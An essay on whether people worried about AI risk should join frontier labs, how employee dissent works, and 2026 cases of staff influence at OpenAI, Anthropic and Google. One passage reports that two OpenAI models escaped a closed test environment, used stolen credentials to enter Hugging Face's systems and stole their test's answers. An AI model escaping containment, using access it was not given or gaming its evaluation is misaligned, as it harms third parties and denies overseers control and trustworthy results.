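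**Persuading colleagues** requires less authority but more skill. 80,000 Hours suggests that an employee might become part of a lab's "conscience", especially at a smaller company. It advises such employees to spend nearly all their time doing their jobs well, because colleagues listen more to high performers. It also warns that a bad argument for caution can make caution look foolish. The researcher about to join a safety team expected to be able to change a team's views but thought changing a whole lab's would be much harder, since even very senior people at OpenAI had failed and left. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a more hopeful view that technical staff can also influence hiring and resist the temptation to take only "true believers".

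OpenAI's staff showed their collective power in 2023, when their threat to leave helped Sam Altman return after the board had fired him, but they used it to support a chief executive rather than restrain him. For people already inside a lab, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* (2026) is more encouraging about influence than the career review. It says they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and credits OpenAI employees with winning clarifications and commitments about the company's political activities. The other two people it names, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, did the work it praises after leaving OpenAI.

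**Being present at a dangerous decision** is the hardest kind of influence to plan for. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a lab in a hurry, where ten employees are seriously worried about losing control of AI and most managers aren't. The ten could still gather evidence of danger and introduce some safeguards, but the lab would reverse any that used much computing power or caused more than slight inconvenience.

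Shlegeris suggested that ten safety-minded researchers might get 3% of a lab's computing power, but readers who knew the labs thought this was optimistic. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, a share proportional to their numbers would be 1%. A critic drawing on experience at Google guessed 0.3%, because managers would give less to work they considered less useful. Another pointed out that 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team and then failed to deliver. The critics also doubted that many useful safeguards could be added without disrupting other people's work.

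An employee in this position would have to see the evidence, recognise what it meant and be able either to stop the project or to alert someone who could. There may never be an obvious moment to act. In a 2025 interview, Karnofsky was asked at what level of capability Anthropic should halt. Speaking for himself, he said that no level would settle the matter. If a model showed concrete signs of wanting to do harm and had the power to do it, he would want to stop. If he only suspected this, he would ask what a pause could achieve, including whether other labs would stop too or dismiss the idea and carry on. A worried researcher might therefore agree with him about the danger but fail to convince him to pause.

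### The case against joining

When engineers ask Joe Rogero, a researcher at MIRI, whether to work at a frontier lab, the answer is "always 'No'", according to Silicon Forward's *Why Joe Rogero Says No to Frontier AI Labs* (2025). Rogero accepts that labs have produced landmark safety research but objects that most of their safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" without solving the hard problems of alignment. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began as alignment research and made chatbots good enough to sell. Developers can also use a test for dangerous abilities as a target for making a model more capable.

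Rogero also rejects joining a lab to raise the alarm later. Labs will reserve the most important information for senior people, so a new recruit is unlikely to see it before colleagues who already intend to speak out. A whistleblower can usually act only once and may wait too long for the right moment. Rogero thinks there is already plenty of evidence of recklessness, so it isn't clear what further discovery would persuade the public.

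*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Remmelt, 2024) gives four reasons to stay away. Safety researchers can't keep up with the complexity of the systems other engineers build. Their methods and findings can help those engineers build more capable products. Competition changes labs' priorities, and managers can fire safety researchers who refuse to do other work. Finally, visible safety work helps a lab recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers, a practice critics call safety-washing.

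Parts of this have some independent support. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles, and it agrees that training on human ratings probably sped up the whole field. But it guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall. Neither side has measured this. The disagreement depends largely on whether methods that work on today's models will help with much more powerful ones. If they will, some acceleration may be acceptable. Rogero believes they won't, in which case the labs are getting more useful products and a false sense of security.

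Safety-washing is also hard to measure. One researcher argued that labs have cheaper ways to win public goodwill than employing people to study human extinction, a subject most customers find strange. Another replied that many talented engineers take the subject seriously, so a lab that wants to hire them benefits from appearing to care about it.

When Remmelt complained that 80,000 Hours was advertising jobs at labs, the charity's staff answered that they disagreed about safety research and thought that even some non-safety jobs could be the best step for some readers. But they removed two of the listings and restored the links to their career review that they had accidentally deleted from the descriptions of the leading labs. While those links were missing, applicants could have gone from a recommended job to the lab's application form without seeing the charity's warnings.

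### Would someone less worried take the job?

A common reply to Rogero and Remmelt is that a lab will fill the post anyway, probably with someone who cares less about safety. Derek Shiller, a commenter, asked Remmelt whether it would be better if nobody at the labs worked on safety. Shiller thought that engineers would take the dangers more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was worried, and that only employees could leave a record of internal warnings. Remmelt replied that if safety jobs are close to ceremonial, it would be better for labs to leave them unfilled and openly admit they are being reckless. He accepted that safety staff might do good overall if some of them blew the whistle on practices that were already harmful, but asked when those who were waiting would act, if not now.

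The replacement argument also reduces the credit a recruit can claim. Suppose a worried researcher would do 3 units of good in a job, after subtracting any harm, and the next candidate would do 2, so the researcher adds only 1 unit by taking it. If the researcher could have done 2 units of good elsewhere, and the other candidate would do none after being turned down, joining leaves the world 1 unit worse off. One defender of joining replied that money for safety work outside the labs is scarce, so the researcher might achieve nothing there. In that case, joining leaves the world 1 unit better off.

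If the work is harmful, a better researcher may do more harm. 80,000 Hours makes this point against people who excuse a harmful job by saying that somebody else would do it. It adds that labs are short of talent, so an extra candidate probably increases the total amount of work done, and that common-sense morality forbids harmful acts even if someone else would have done them. Many people apply for safety jobs, but if few are good enough, a lab may leave a post empty when its first choice declines.

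The reply best answers Remmelt's worry about managers changing a researcher's duties. A less concerned replacement would presumably accept the change more readily, though this matters only if the worried recruit would refuse it. The reply is a much weaker answer to the charge of safety-washing, since an unknown replacement would give the lab less credibility. Carlsmith saw this problem and published his disagreements with Anthropic partly so that people wouldn't take his move as a full endorsement.

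The argument also depends on the lab. Anthropic already employs many worried people and looks for more, so if one worried candidate declines a job there, the next may be just as concerned. A contributor to the discussion of Shlegeris's essay made an exception for Anthropic for roughly this reason, saying one more person would add less to its safeguards. By this reasoning, a worried recruit would make the most difference at a lab with few such people, but managers there would also be the least inclined to listen.

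### Bargaining before signing

An anonymous lab employee argues that candidates have unusual influence between receiving an offer and accepting it. By then the lab has decided it wants them, and a recruiter will have to explain a refusal to a manager. Candidates can say the decision would be easy if the lab had, for example, a properly staffed alignment team, a credible public safety plan or better information security. Those who decline can tell the recruiter which missing safeguard was the reason, and those who accept can publicly praise the lab's good practices so that rivals see what attracts people.

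The leverage candidates have before joining fits Clark, Golder and Golder's game of exit and voice. A candidate with another good offer can credibly threaten to turn the lab down, has no unvested shares there to lose and doesn't yet depend on its managers for promotion. Amodei's request that recruits tell rival labs why they turned them down relies on the same leverage.

There is little evidence that candidates can change a lab by making requests before they join. The anonymous author has "seen offer holders win concessions" and heard recruiters say that such requests influence a lab's strategy, but doesn't name any labs or describe any concessions. The author's other example is Google, which changed its rules on sexual harassment and let a Pentagon contract lapse after mass protests by employees, but what many employees won together is weak evidence of what one candidate can get.

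Carlsmith's agreement on public writing is a documented case of a recruit settling terms in advance. It protected his freedom to speak but did not commit Anthropic to changing how it trains or releases models. A lab can easily grant a personal exception like this, whereas a larger safety team or a stricter release policy would affect everyone and take money or time from other work. Candidates who want changes of that size would probably have to ask for the same thing in large numbers. They would also need the lab to answer in writing, because they lose most of their bargaining power once they sign.

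## How does being hired for one's concerns affect the decision to voice them?

Researchers whom a lab hires because of their concerns have some advantages when they want to object. They care more about the outcome than most of their colleagues do. They would also be hard to replace, so managers have a reason not to sideline them. And they can remind a manager that the lab knew their views when it made the offer, which makes it awkward to treat an objection as disloyalty.

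But the same researcher usually has unvested shares to lose, and may feel loyal to the managers and colleagues an objection would upset. Someone who joined to have influence may also want to save it for a more important dispute. And after a year or two among people who believe the company is good for the world, the researcher may come to agree with them and find less to object to.

### A simple model

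A model with invented numbers can illustrate how these forces combine. Suppose an employee speaks up when

*p* × *B* > *r* × (*V* + *E*)

Here *p* is the chance that objecting will change the decision, and *B* is the good that the change would do. On the other side, *r* is the chance that objecting will cost the employee their standing or their job, *V* is the value of the influence they would otherwise have in future, and *E* is the value of their unvested shares. The employee measures *B*, *V* and *E* on one scale, so *E* is small for somebody who cares little about money. (The model slightly exaggerates the risk, because an employee who loses only their standing keeps their shares.)

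Let *p* = 0.1, *B* = 10, *r* = 0.2 and *V* = 3. An employee without shares speaks, because *pB* = 1.0 is more than *rV* = 0.6. If the employee has shares with *E* = 3, they stay silent, because *r*(*V* + *E*) = 1.2 is more than 1.0. A more worried colleague with the same shares, for whom *B* = 15, speaks because *pB* = 1.5 is more than 1.2. If this colleague then learns that managers almost never change their minds, and that *p* is really 0.05, *pB* falls to 0.75. The colleague then stays silent too, because 0.75 is less than 1.2.

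Worry may have less effect than this example suggests. A person who thinks the dangers are 50% more serious should also put 50% more value on later chances to reduce them. If *B* rises from 10 to 15 and *V* from 3 to 4.5, both sides equal 1.5 and the employee has no reason to prefer speaking to silence. When worry raises *B* and *V* in proportion, it only makes the shares matter less by comparison, so it can't lead anyone to speak who would have kept quiet even if they held no shares.

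Being hard to replace lowers the risk, *r*. If it halves *r* to 0.1, the employee with *B* = 10 and shares speaks, since 1.0 is now more than 0.6. But managers who expect a researcher to worry may tolerate the objections and discount them, as Hirschman noticed with official dissenters. Suppose this lowers *r* to 0.05 and *p* to 0.04. The employee still speaks (0.4 against 0.3), but only one objection in 25 changes a decision. A lab could therefore have a lot of internal dissent that changes very few decisions.

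### Waiting for a bigger dispute

If all disputes were equally important, the employee in this model would gain nothing by saving influence for later. Leaving the shares aside, suppose the employee expects an endless series of disputes with *B* = 10. Each objection is worth 1.0 and has a 20% chance of being the last, so the employee can expect to make about five. Their future influence is worth 5, and a 20% risk of losing it is an expected loss of 1.0, which is no more than they gain by speaking now. If the number of disputes is limited, the expected loss is even smaller.

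However, people who worry about AI tend to expect the stakes to rise as models become more powerful. Suppose this year's dispute has *B* = 10, and the employee expects disputes worth 20 next year and 40 the year after. If they keep quiet now and speak both times later, the first objection is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2. They have an 80% chance of keeping their standing after that, so the second is worth 0.8 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.2. Their future influence is therefore worth 5.2 in total. Speaking now carries a 20% chance of losing it, which is an expected loss of 0.2 × 5.2 = 1.04. That is slightly more than the 1.0 they would gain by speaking, so they wait.

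A year later the dispute worth 20 arrives. If the employee now expects disputes worth 40 and 80 to follow, every figure doubles, to 2.0 against 2.08, and they wait again. Someone who always expects two more doublings will never speak, because each year they put off objecting to protect their influence for later objections.

If all the worried employees at a lab reason like this, managers hear from none of them. Employees may also hope that somebody else will go first and take most of the risk. Acting together would help. If ten people objected at once, *p* might rise to 0.4 and each person's *r* might fall to 0.05, so even those with shares would have 4.0 in favor of speaking up and 0.3 against. But somebody would first have to start the conversation in which they discovered that they agreed.

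### Workers who believe in the mission

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models a worker who cares about what their employer does as well as what it pays. The worker's project succeeds with probability equal to their effort, *e*. Success is worth θ to the worker for its own sake, and the employer also pays a bonus, *b*, if the project succeeds. Effort costs the worker *e*²/2, so the worker chooses *e* = *b* + θ. A worker who cares more about the mission therefore needs a smaller bonus to put in the same effort, with each unit of θ replacing one unit of *b*.

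If a worker has no good offers elsewhere and values success at θ, less than the employer's value of π, the employer's best bonus is (π − θ)/2. When π = 0.6, a worker who cares only about money (θ = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3, and the project has a 30% chance of success. A worker with θ = 0.2 gets a smaller bonus of 0.2, but the chance of success rises to 40%.

In this model, workers can influence an employer's decisions without voicing their concerns. Before paying the fixed wage, the employer expects to earn (π + θ)²/4. Suppose a change of direction would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7 but destroy the workers' belief in the mission. An employer whose workers never cared about the mission (θ = 0) would make the change, since its return would rise from 0.09 to 0.1225. An employer whose workers had θ = 0.2 would not, since its return would fall from 0.16 to 0.1225. But if the change raised π to 0.9, the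 second employer would also go ahead, since its return would rise to 0.2025. By this reasoning, a lab's safety-minded staff can restrain it when the commercial gain from a risky decision is modest, but not when it is very large.

Researchers at frontier labs have good offers elsewhere. Besley and Ghatak show that an employer must then match the market offer, less a discount for the worker's attachment to the mission. A lab that disillusioned its researchers would lose that discount. Besley and Ghatak also argue that workers who fear "mission drift" are harder to recruit, which gives an organisation a reason to appoint trustees to guard its mission. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a similar purpose.

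The theory applies less well to open disagreement. Workers in the model choose how hard to work, but they can't argue with the employer or warn the public. They are also most productive when they agree with the employer about the mission, so a lab that was very good at recruiting people who shared its outlook would have fewer employees inclined to object. Besley and Ghatak use shared missions to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation. Anthropic's mission includes both developing advanced AI and doing so responsibly, and staff who believe in both parts might resist a proposal to stop training models just as they would resist a reckless release.

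Field experiments support the idea that a social purpose attracts workers. In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List used data from more than 1,100 job seekers and found that advertising the work as socially oriented attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as a 36% wage increase. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran experiments with a fictitious company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, and with a real start-up on the freelance marketplace Elance. Workers who learned about the employer's social responsibility asked for less pay.

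The evidence on how such workers then behave is mixed. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, an experiment with more than 1,500 workers, found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the employer introduced a socially responsible programme. The researchers attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. But when Burbano and Chiles (2018) surveyed full-time US workers, those who saw their employer as socially responsible said they were less likely to lie to it, apparently because they would feel worse about doing so.

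Neither result applies easily to a researcher at a lab. Shirking and lying harm the employer, whereas a good objection may help it. Moral licensing could lead a researcher to feel that joining the more careful lab was enough, and to avoid an unpleasant argument. A sense of obligation could make the same researcher more honest with managers but less willing to embarrass the company in public. The experiments on shirking and pay also involved short jobs for strangers, where workers had no shares, no long friendships with colleagues and little reason to care about the employer's next decision.

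### Why employees keep quiet

Employees in ordinary workplaces often stay silent about problems. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports on interviews with 40 full-time employees recruited from part-time MBA classes, many of whom worked in finance and consulting. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

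The most common fear, which 30% of interviewees mentioned, was that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers. 27.5% mentioned damage to relationships, 25% thought that speaking up would make no difference, and 22.5% feared punishment such as losing a job or a promotion. A fifth worried about hurting somebody else, for example by making a boss look bad. People could give more than one reason.

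In the simple model's terms, many of these employees worried more about *V* than about their pay. Milliken and colleagues suggest that a bad label can gradually destroy a person's influence. Coworkers start to read innocent questions as attempts to cause trouble. They share less information and cooperate less, the person's work suffers, and the poor work then seems to confirm the label. Employees could still fear this even if a lab promised never to dismiss anyone for objecting. The fear could be especially strong among safety researchers, who rely on other teams for computing power and access to models.

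Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to speak to weighing expected benefits and drawbacks, as in the model above, but add that fear can distort this judgment. Frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate *r*. Employees also learn from each other. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it.

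Morrison and Milliken (2000) offered a theory of how silence spreads through an organisation in *Organizational silence*, and summarised it for a wider audience in *Sounds of Silence*. Managers dislike bad news, particularly from subordinates, and often believe that they know best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation. So they seldom ask for criticism, and react badly when they get it. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, sometimes on little evidence. If someone objects to a policy and then misses a promotion, colleagues may connect the two even if the objection had nothing to do with it. Managers may also mistake the resulting silence for agreement.

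Labs differ from this picture in some ways. Interviews that reward a well-argued challenge are a sign to recruits that the company values criticism, as are chief executives who answer hard questions from staff. Researchers are also used to criticising each other's work. But Morrison and Milliken expect shared beliefs to form fastest among similar people who depend on each other and talk a lot, which fairly describes a safety team. If some members came to believe that objecting was useless, the belief could quickly spread to the whole team, including new recruits who had never tried.

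The interviews with the MBA students can't show how common silence is at labs. The sample was small, nobody in it worked at a frontier lab, and the students volunteered for a study about speaking to superiors. They also averaged four years in their jobs and often blamed their silence on low rank or inexperience, so a famous researcher with several job offers might feel much freer to speak up.

### Ethics staff and software engineers

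The closest comparison to safety-minded recruits is people whom technology companies hired to make their AI systems fairer and less harmful. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on such problems. Most described their colleagues as friendly and willing to help, but they rarely had the authority to require changes before a launch, so they depended on persuasion and sympathetic managers. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team "getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

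Some people avoided the subject they had come to work on in order to be persuasive. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and offered instead to help them make a better product. This can work well for a fault that customers would notice. It helps much less when someone thinks the company shouldn't launch the product at all, because that objection is hard to present as an improvement.

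Companies' performance measures also worked against ethics staff. Teams had targets for revenue or users, and anyone who wanted to slow something down had to prove that the harm would cost more than the delay. An intern whose job was to find such proof never saw any that was convincing enough. Because the company kept reorganising, he also had three bosses in three months, and others lost the personal contacts they relied on to get things done. In a smaller check, Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

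Several interviewees thought they were taking a personal risk by raising concerns. One man, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to be the one who had to report a serious problem just before or after a launch, with no protection. Some women and members of ethnic minorities felt they had a stronger duty to speak and took a greater risk by doing so. At a few companies, though, every product had to go through an early ethics assessment, and sensitive ones went to a committee, so raising a problem no longer depended on one person's courage. Staff there generally liked this arrangement.

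These interviews show that a company can hire people for their concerns and still give them too little power to act on those concerns, but not how often this happens. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, or the most eager to. Frontier labs also differ from the companies in the study, which had at least 6,000 employees and treated ethics as a side issue. Labs' safety frameworks now require certain tests before a launch, and safety researchers are scarcer than most ethics staff were. Still, safety staff at a lab in a hurry to launch a model are in much the same position as the ethics staff in the study.

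Software engineers are a useful comparison because they are in demand even when nobody has hired them for their ethics. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) reports 115 survey responses from people who had ethical concerns about software they worked on, and interviews with 21 of them. The concerns ranged from bugs to the company's purpose, and the larger ones were harder to resolve. When an engineer reported a possible fault in simulations of construction cranes, the company investigated at once and fixed a data error. An engineer at a payday lender objected to the business itself and saw no point in saying so, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

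The same pattern would be a problem for safety-minded recruits, because *p* would be lowest where *B* is highest. A researcher who reports a broken safeguard is asking the lab to do something it already wants to do, whereas one who thinks the next model is too dangerous to train is closer to the engineer at the payday lender. If the second concern is ten times as important but raising it is a tenth as likely to succeed, *p* × *B* is the same, and the researcher risks offending more powerful people.

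Being hard to replace did help some engineers. One told a manager at a company that made hospital software that he would rather be dismissed than release a rushed update that might endanger patients, and the company reconsidered. Another believed that a project had probably collapsed after he left because nobody else there could finish it. But other companies hired a replacement. Several engineers also said that savings or parents who would support them had made it easier to act, while others said that dependants or a visa tied to their job had made it harder. A lab's high salaries could therefore make dissent easier for employees who save a lot of their pay, even as their unvested shares make it harder.

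Some engineers found it easier to object when they trusted their managers, but others said a likeable boss made it harder. One thought working remotely had helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Access to leaders may have a similarly uncertain effect at labs. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an employee describes asking in February 2026 how to help get Google out of the Department of Homeland Security's supply chain. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, suggested emailing the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud directly. Such openness makes it easier to object, but gives the employee little indication of whether objecting will work.

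Widder and colleagues warn that their participants chose to take part because they had concerns, so the results can't show how many engineers have such concerns or how often objections succeed. Participants were also describing their own conduct, sometimes long afterwards. Their accounts are better evidence of what can help or hinder an objector than of how much each factor matters.

### Does lab work change people's judgement?

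Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks that working at a lab can remove an employee's disagreement, rather than just make them afraid to voice it. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025), she argued that one recruit can't change a company of 1,000 people that has duties to investors and is racing its rivals. "The influence goes entirely the other way," she wrote. In the simple model, the recruit's estimate of *B* would drift down. An employee with shares who once put *B* at 15 would fall silent once they put it at 11 (1.1 against 1.2), without feeling that they were holding anything back.

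Elmore once favoured putting safety-minded people into OpenAI, when the labs were small enough for newcomers to shape their culture. She changed her mind around the time ChatGPT made the technology commercially valuable. She believes the harm extends beyond employees, because people who hope for a job at a lab, or have friends at one, also avoid criticising it. *The Moral Critic of the AI Industry* reports that she responded "Sellout" when Joe Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic.

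Her main evidence is that OpenAI was willing to discard its safety teams and that Anthropic keeps building larger models. This supports her view that recruits have little influence, but it doesn't show that their judgement has changed. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI when he resigned, which is a counterexample to the claim that working at a lab corrupts everyone. Many others may still have changed their views without anyone noticing, including themselves.

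Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Elmore's advice was overstated and that the idea that corruption was inevitable didn't match his impression of the people involved. He accepted that ties to labs might keep some people from speaking out, but thought the pressure was greater on those who wanted jobs in AI policy. He also argued that lab experience makes people better informed and gives the public more reason to listen to them. Another commenter, calebp, listed ways employees could do good, including changing colleagues' views and alerting governments, though he didn't claim that these benefits necessarily outweighed the downsides.

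A third commenter, Jason, took no side on whether people should join but thought Elmore had raised a serious possibility. He wrote that people probably underestimate how much money and prestige affect their beliefs, and overestimate how much they influence others relative to how much others influence them. Almost everyone thinks of themselves as a net influencer, he noted, which can't be true of them all. His point doesn't prove that safety-minded recruits are the ones who give way, but a newcomer among hundreds of colleagues who disagree is not in a strong position to influence them.

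Researchers could test the claim by surveying people with job offers from labs before they decide, and then every year afterwards, whether or not they join. The questions could cover how dangerous they think AI is, how far they trust the lab and what would make them resign. Researchers would also need to keep surveying people who leave, because resignations can change the share of staff who hold a view without anyone changing their mind. If 50 of 100 recruits distrust a lab's leaders and 25 of those 50 resign, the share of remaining recruits who distrust the leaders falls from 50% to 33%.

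If people who joined became less worried than those who declined, it might be because they saw reassuring evidence that outsiders can't see. Elmore's explanation would look stronger if their views shifted mainly on questions that affected the lab's profits, or shifted back after they had left and sold their shares. It would look weaker if independent experts who saw the same evidence changed their minds in the same way. Carlsmith, who accepts that his shares create a conflict of interest, published his views in an essay about joining Anthropic, so his later views can be compared with them.

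Jason suggested that employees live well below their salary and keep friends outside the lab, so that leaving would be less painful. He also suggested that they announce in advance which events would make them reconsider their job and which would make them quit. This would guard against endless waiting and drifting beliefs, because they would already have decided which disputes were big enough to act on. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitments would have been a clear test for any employee who had named such a change as a reason to leave.

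## Has dissent by employees changed what labs do?

Employees have probably changed some decisions at frontier labs, but in nearly every known case there was also another reason for the change, such as political pressure, bad publicity or the behaviour of the models. The boldest account of their influence is an October 2026 Axios article in which Curi described a small group of elite researchers who challenge executives, shape policy and complicate their companies' negotiations with Washington. Labs need these researchers and let them speak fairly freely on X. Curi wrote that any deal a lab makes with the Trump administration or with its rivals will therefore also have to satisfy its top scientists. This freedom has limits, since OpenAI dismissed three employees the day before the article appeared, allegedly for mishandling sensitive information.

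Curi's main examples are a political donation, two state bills and a dispute with the Pentagon.

### Brockman's $25 million

In 2025, OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections. The group said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026, and in February it told the New York Times that it expected the money by the end of March. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the money never came.

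OpenAI employees had criticised the first donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman replied that he had given the money personally. The subject came up again on 28 May, when Build American AI, a nonprofit affiliated with the super PAC, supported an Illinois AI bill but objected to its requirement for third-party audits. Gizmodo links the renewed attention to the statement OpenAI published four days later.

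Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave staff a preview of the company's statement *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). The statement said that no outside political group spoke for OpenAI, that the company had never donated to a super PAC and that it could not see into Leading the Future's operations. Ten days later Brockman, OpenAI's president, told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that he and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time".

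The message is the best evidence in any of these cases that employees affected a decision. Brockman made the decision, and he brought up the effect on his colleagues himself, in a message meant for them, not the public. But the second payment was already more than two months late when he wrote the message, so he may have changed his mind earlier and for another reason. In a May interview he had said he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC, credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI.

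In July, Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees had given the Guardrails Alliance a total of more than $215,000. The news came a month after Brockman's message, so it can't have prompted the message. The gifts also came to less than 1% of what he withheld. If the employees' complaints did stop the second payment, they had far more effect on the election than the employees' own money.

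Even so, Leading the Future could manage without Brockman, since it had taken $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI's employees got a statement that some people found misleading. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* complains that OpenAI left out executive Chris Lehane's role in setting up the super PAC.

### The Illinois and California bills

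OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois in 2026 and, at the last moment, a bill on independent auditing in California. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. A spokesperson accepted that OpenAI has a lot of internal debate, but said its positions ultimately follow from "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how quickly it is advancing.

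In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They then used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and stole the answers to the test they were taking. An incident this alarming might well have led an executive who had opposed audits to reconsider, regardless of what the staff thought.

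But OpenAI's explanation doesn't rule out the employees' explanation. Executives learn much of what they know about a model, including what the test results mean, from the researchers who test it. Both sides also have reasons to slant their accounts. Employees would like the credit, and the company would invite more demands if it admitted giving in to its staff.

A third explanation, which people close to the companies gave Curi, is that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and were trying to make the rules as favourable as possible. This would fit with the support coming only at the last moment, when opposing the California bill may have looked pointless. It would help to know whether OpenAI first asked for amendments that weakened the bill, and whether its researchers objected to them.

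### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen such restrictions. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* mentions reports that both companies were negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

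Anthropic's leaders made and defended the refusal themselves, so employees can't take much credit for it. Curi claims only that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to reach a deal. That is plausible, because a company that had recruited people by appealing to its values would find it hard to back down in front of them. But Curi doesn't name any term that Anthropic rejected because of its staff, and the company's leaders may have wanted to hold out anyway.

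The letter's signatories had noticed a limit on what staff at a single lab can do. If Anthropic's employees kept their company out of a contract and OpenAI then accepted it, the military would still get what it wanted. To prevent this, employees would have to hold back several labs at once.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, in a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand employees of competing labs asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. They wrote that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that this was not guaranteed. The leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, they said, and there was a real risk that capabilities would then advance faster than anyone could understand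 or control. They argued that society might need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, but that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet had the means to slow the whole frontier.

They did not ask any lab to slow down at that point. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem they had in mind a prisoner's dilemma. To use invented numbers, suppose two labs each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1. If employees persuade only their own lab to slow down, its payoff falls from 1 to 0, but it rises to 3 if they get a government to make both labs slow down.

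A lab may lose less by acting alone than the numbers imply. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz strongly supported the statement but argued that every lab spends too little on alignment even for its own self-interest. If so, a lab could move some effort from capabilities to safety without waiting for other labs.

#### Who signed

On the first day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The copy has 1,134 signatures: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from smaller companies. Mowshowitz reproduces a slightly later count, from that evening, which compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. The total had reached 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) noted that Ilya Sutskever had signed.

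| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The shares are rough, partly because some of the Google signatories work outside DeepMind and many employees who agreed with the statement may not have heard about it in time. But Anthropic's staff signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, as one would expect if Anthropic selects for people who worry about AI.

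Several people whom labs had hired for their work on safety signed the statement, including Jan Leike, Joe Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training Anthropic's models and resigned six weeks later, also signed. So did many lab leaders, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Signing alongside one's chief executive is hardly dissent. Yet 267 people, nearly a quarter of those on the first day's list, signed anonymously. Some may have feared abuse from strangers, but others may have doubted that their managers would welcome their signature.

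The Decoder observed that the signatories don't agree with each other. Leo Gao of OpenAI said the world must slow down a "deadly race" to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI signatory opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they didn't want a pause.

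The statement's wording let all of them sign. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it was too soft, and compared it to engineers announcing that a bridge could greatly improve people's commutes when they disagreed about whether it would collapse. He also thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the vagueness was deliberate but defended it as the way to get the most support. The compromise makes the statement weak evidence of what employees would want a lab to do in any particular dispute.

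#### What the labs did next

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within about a day. Endorsing it required nothing of them immediately, and Anthropic already wanted what its employees were asking the government for. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had published research in June arguing that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development.

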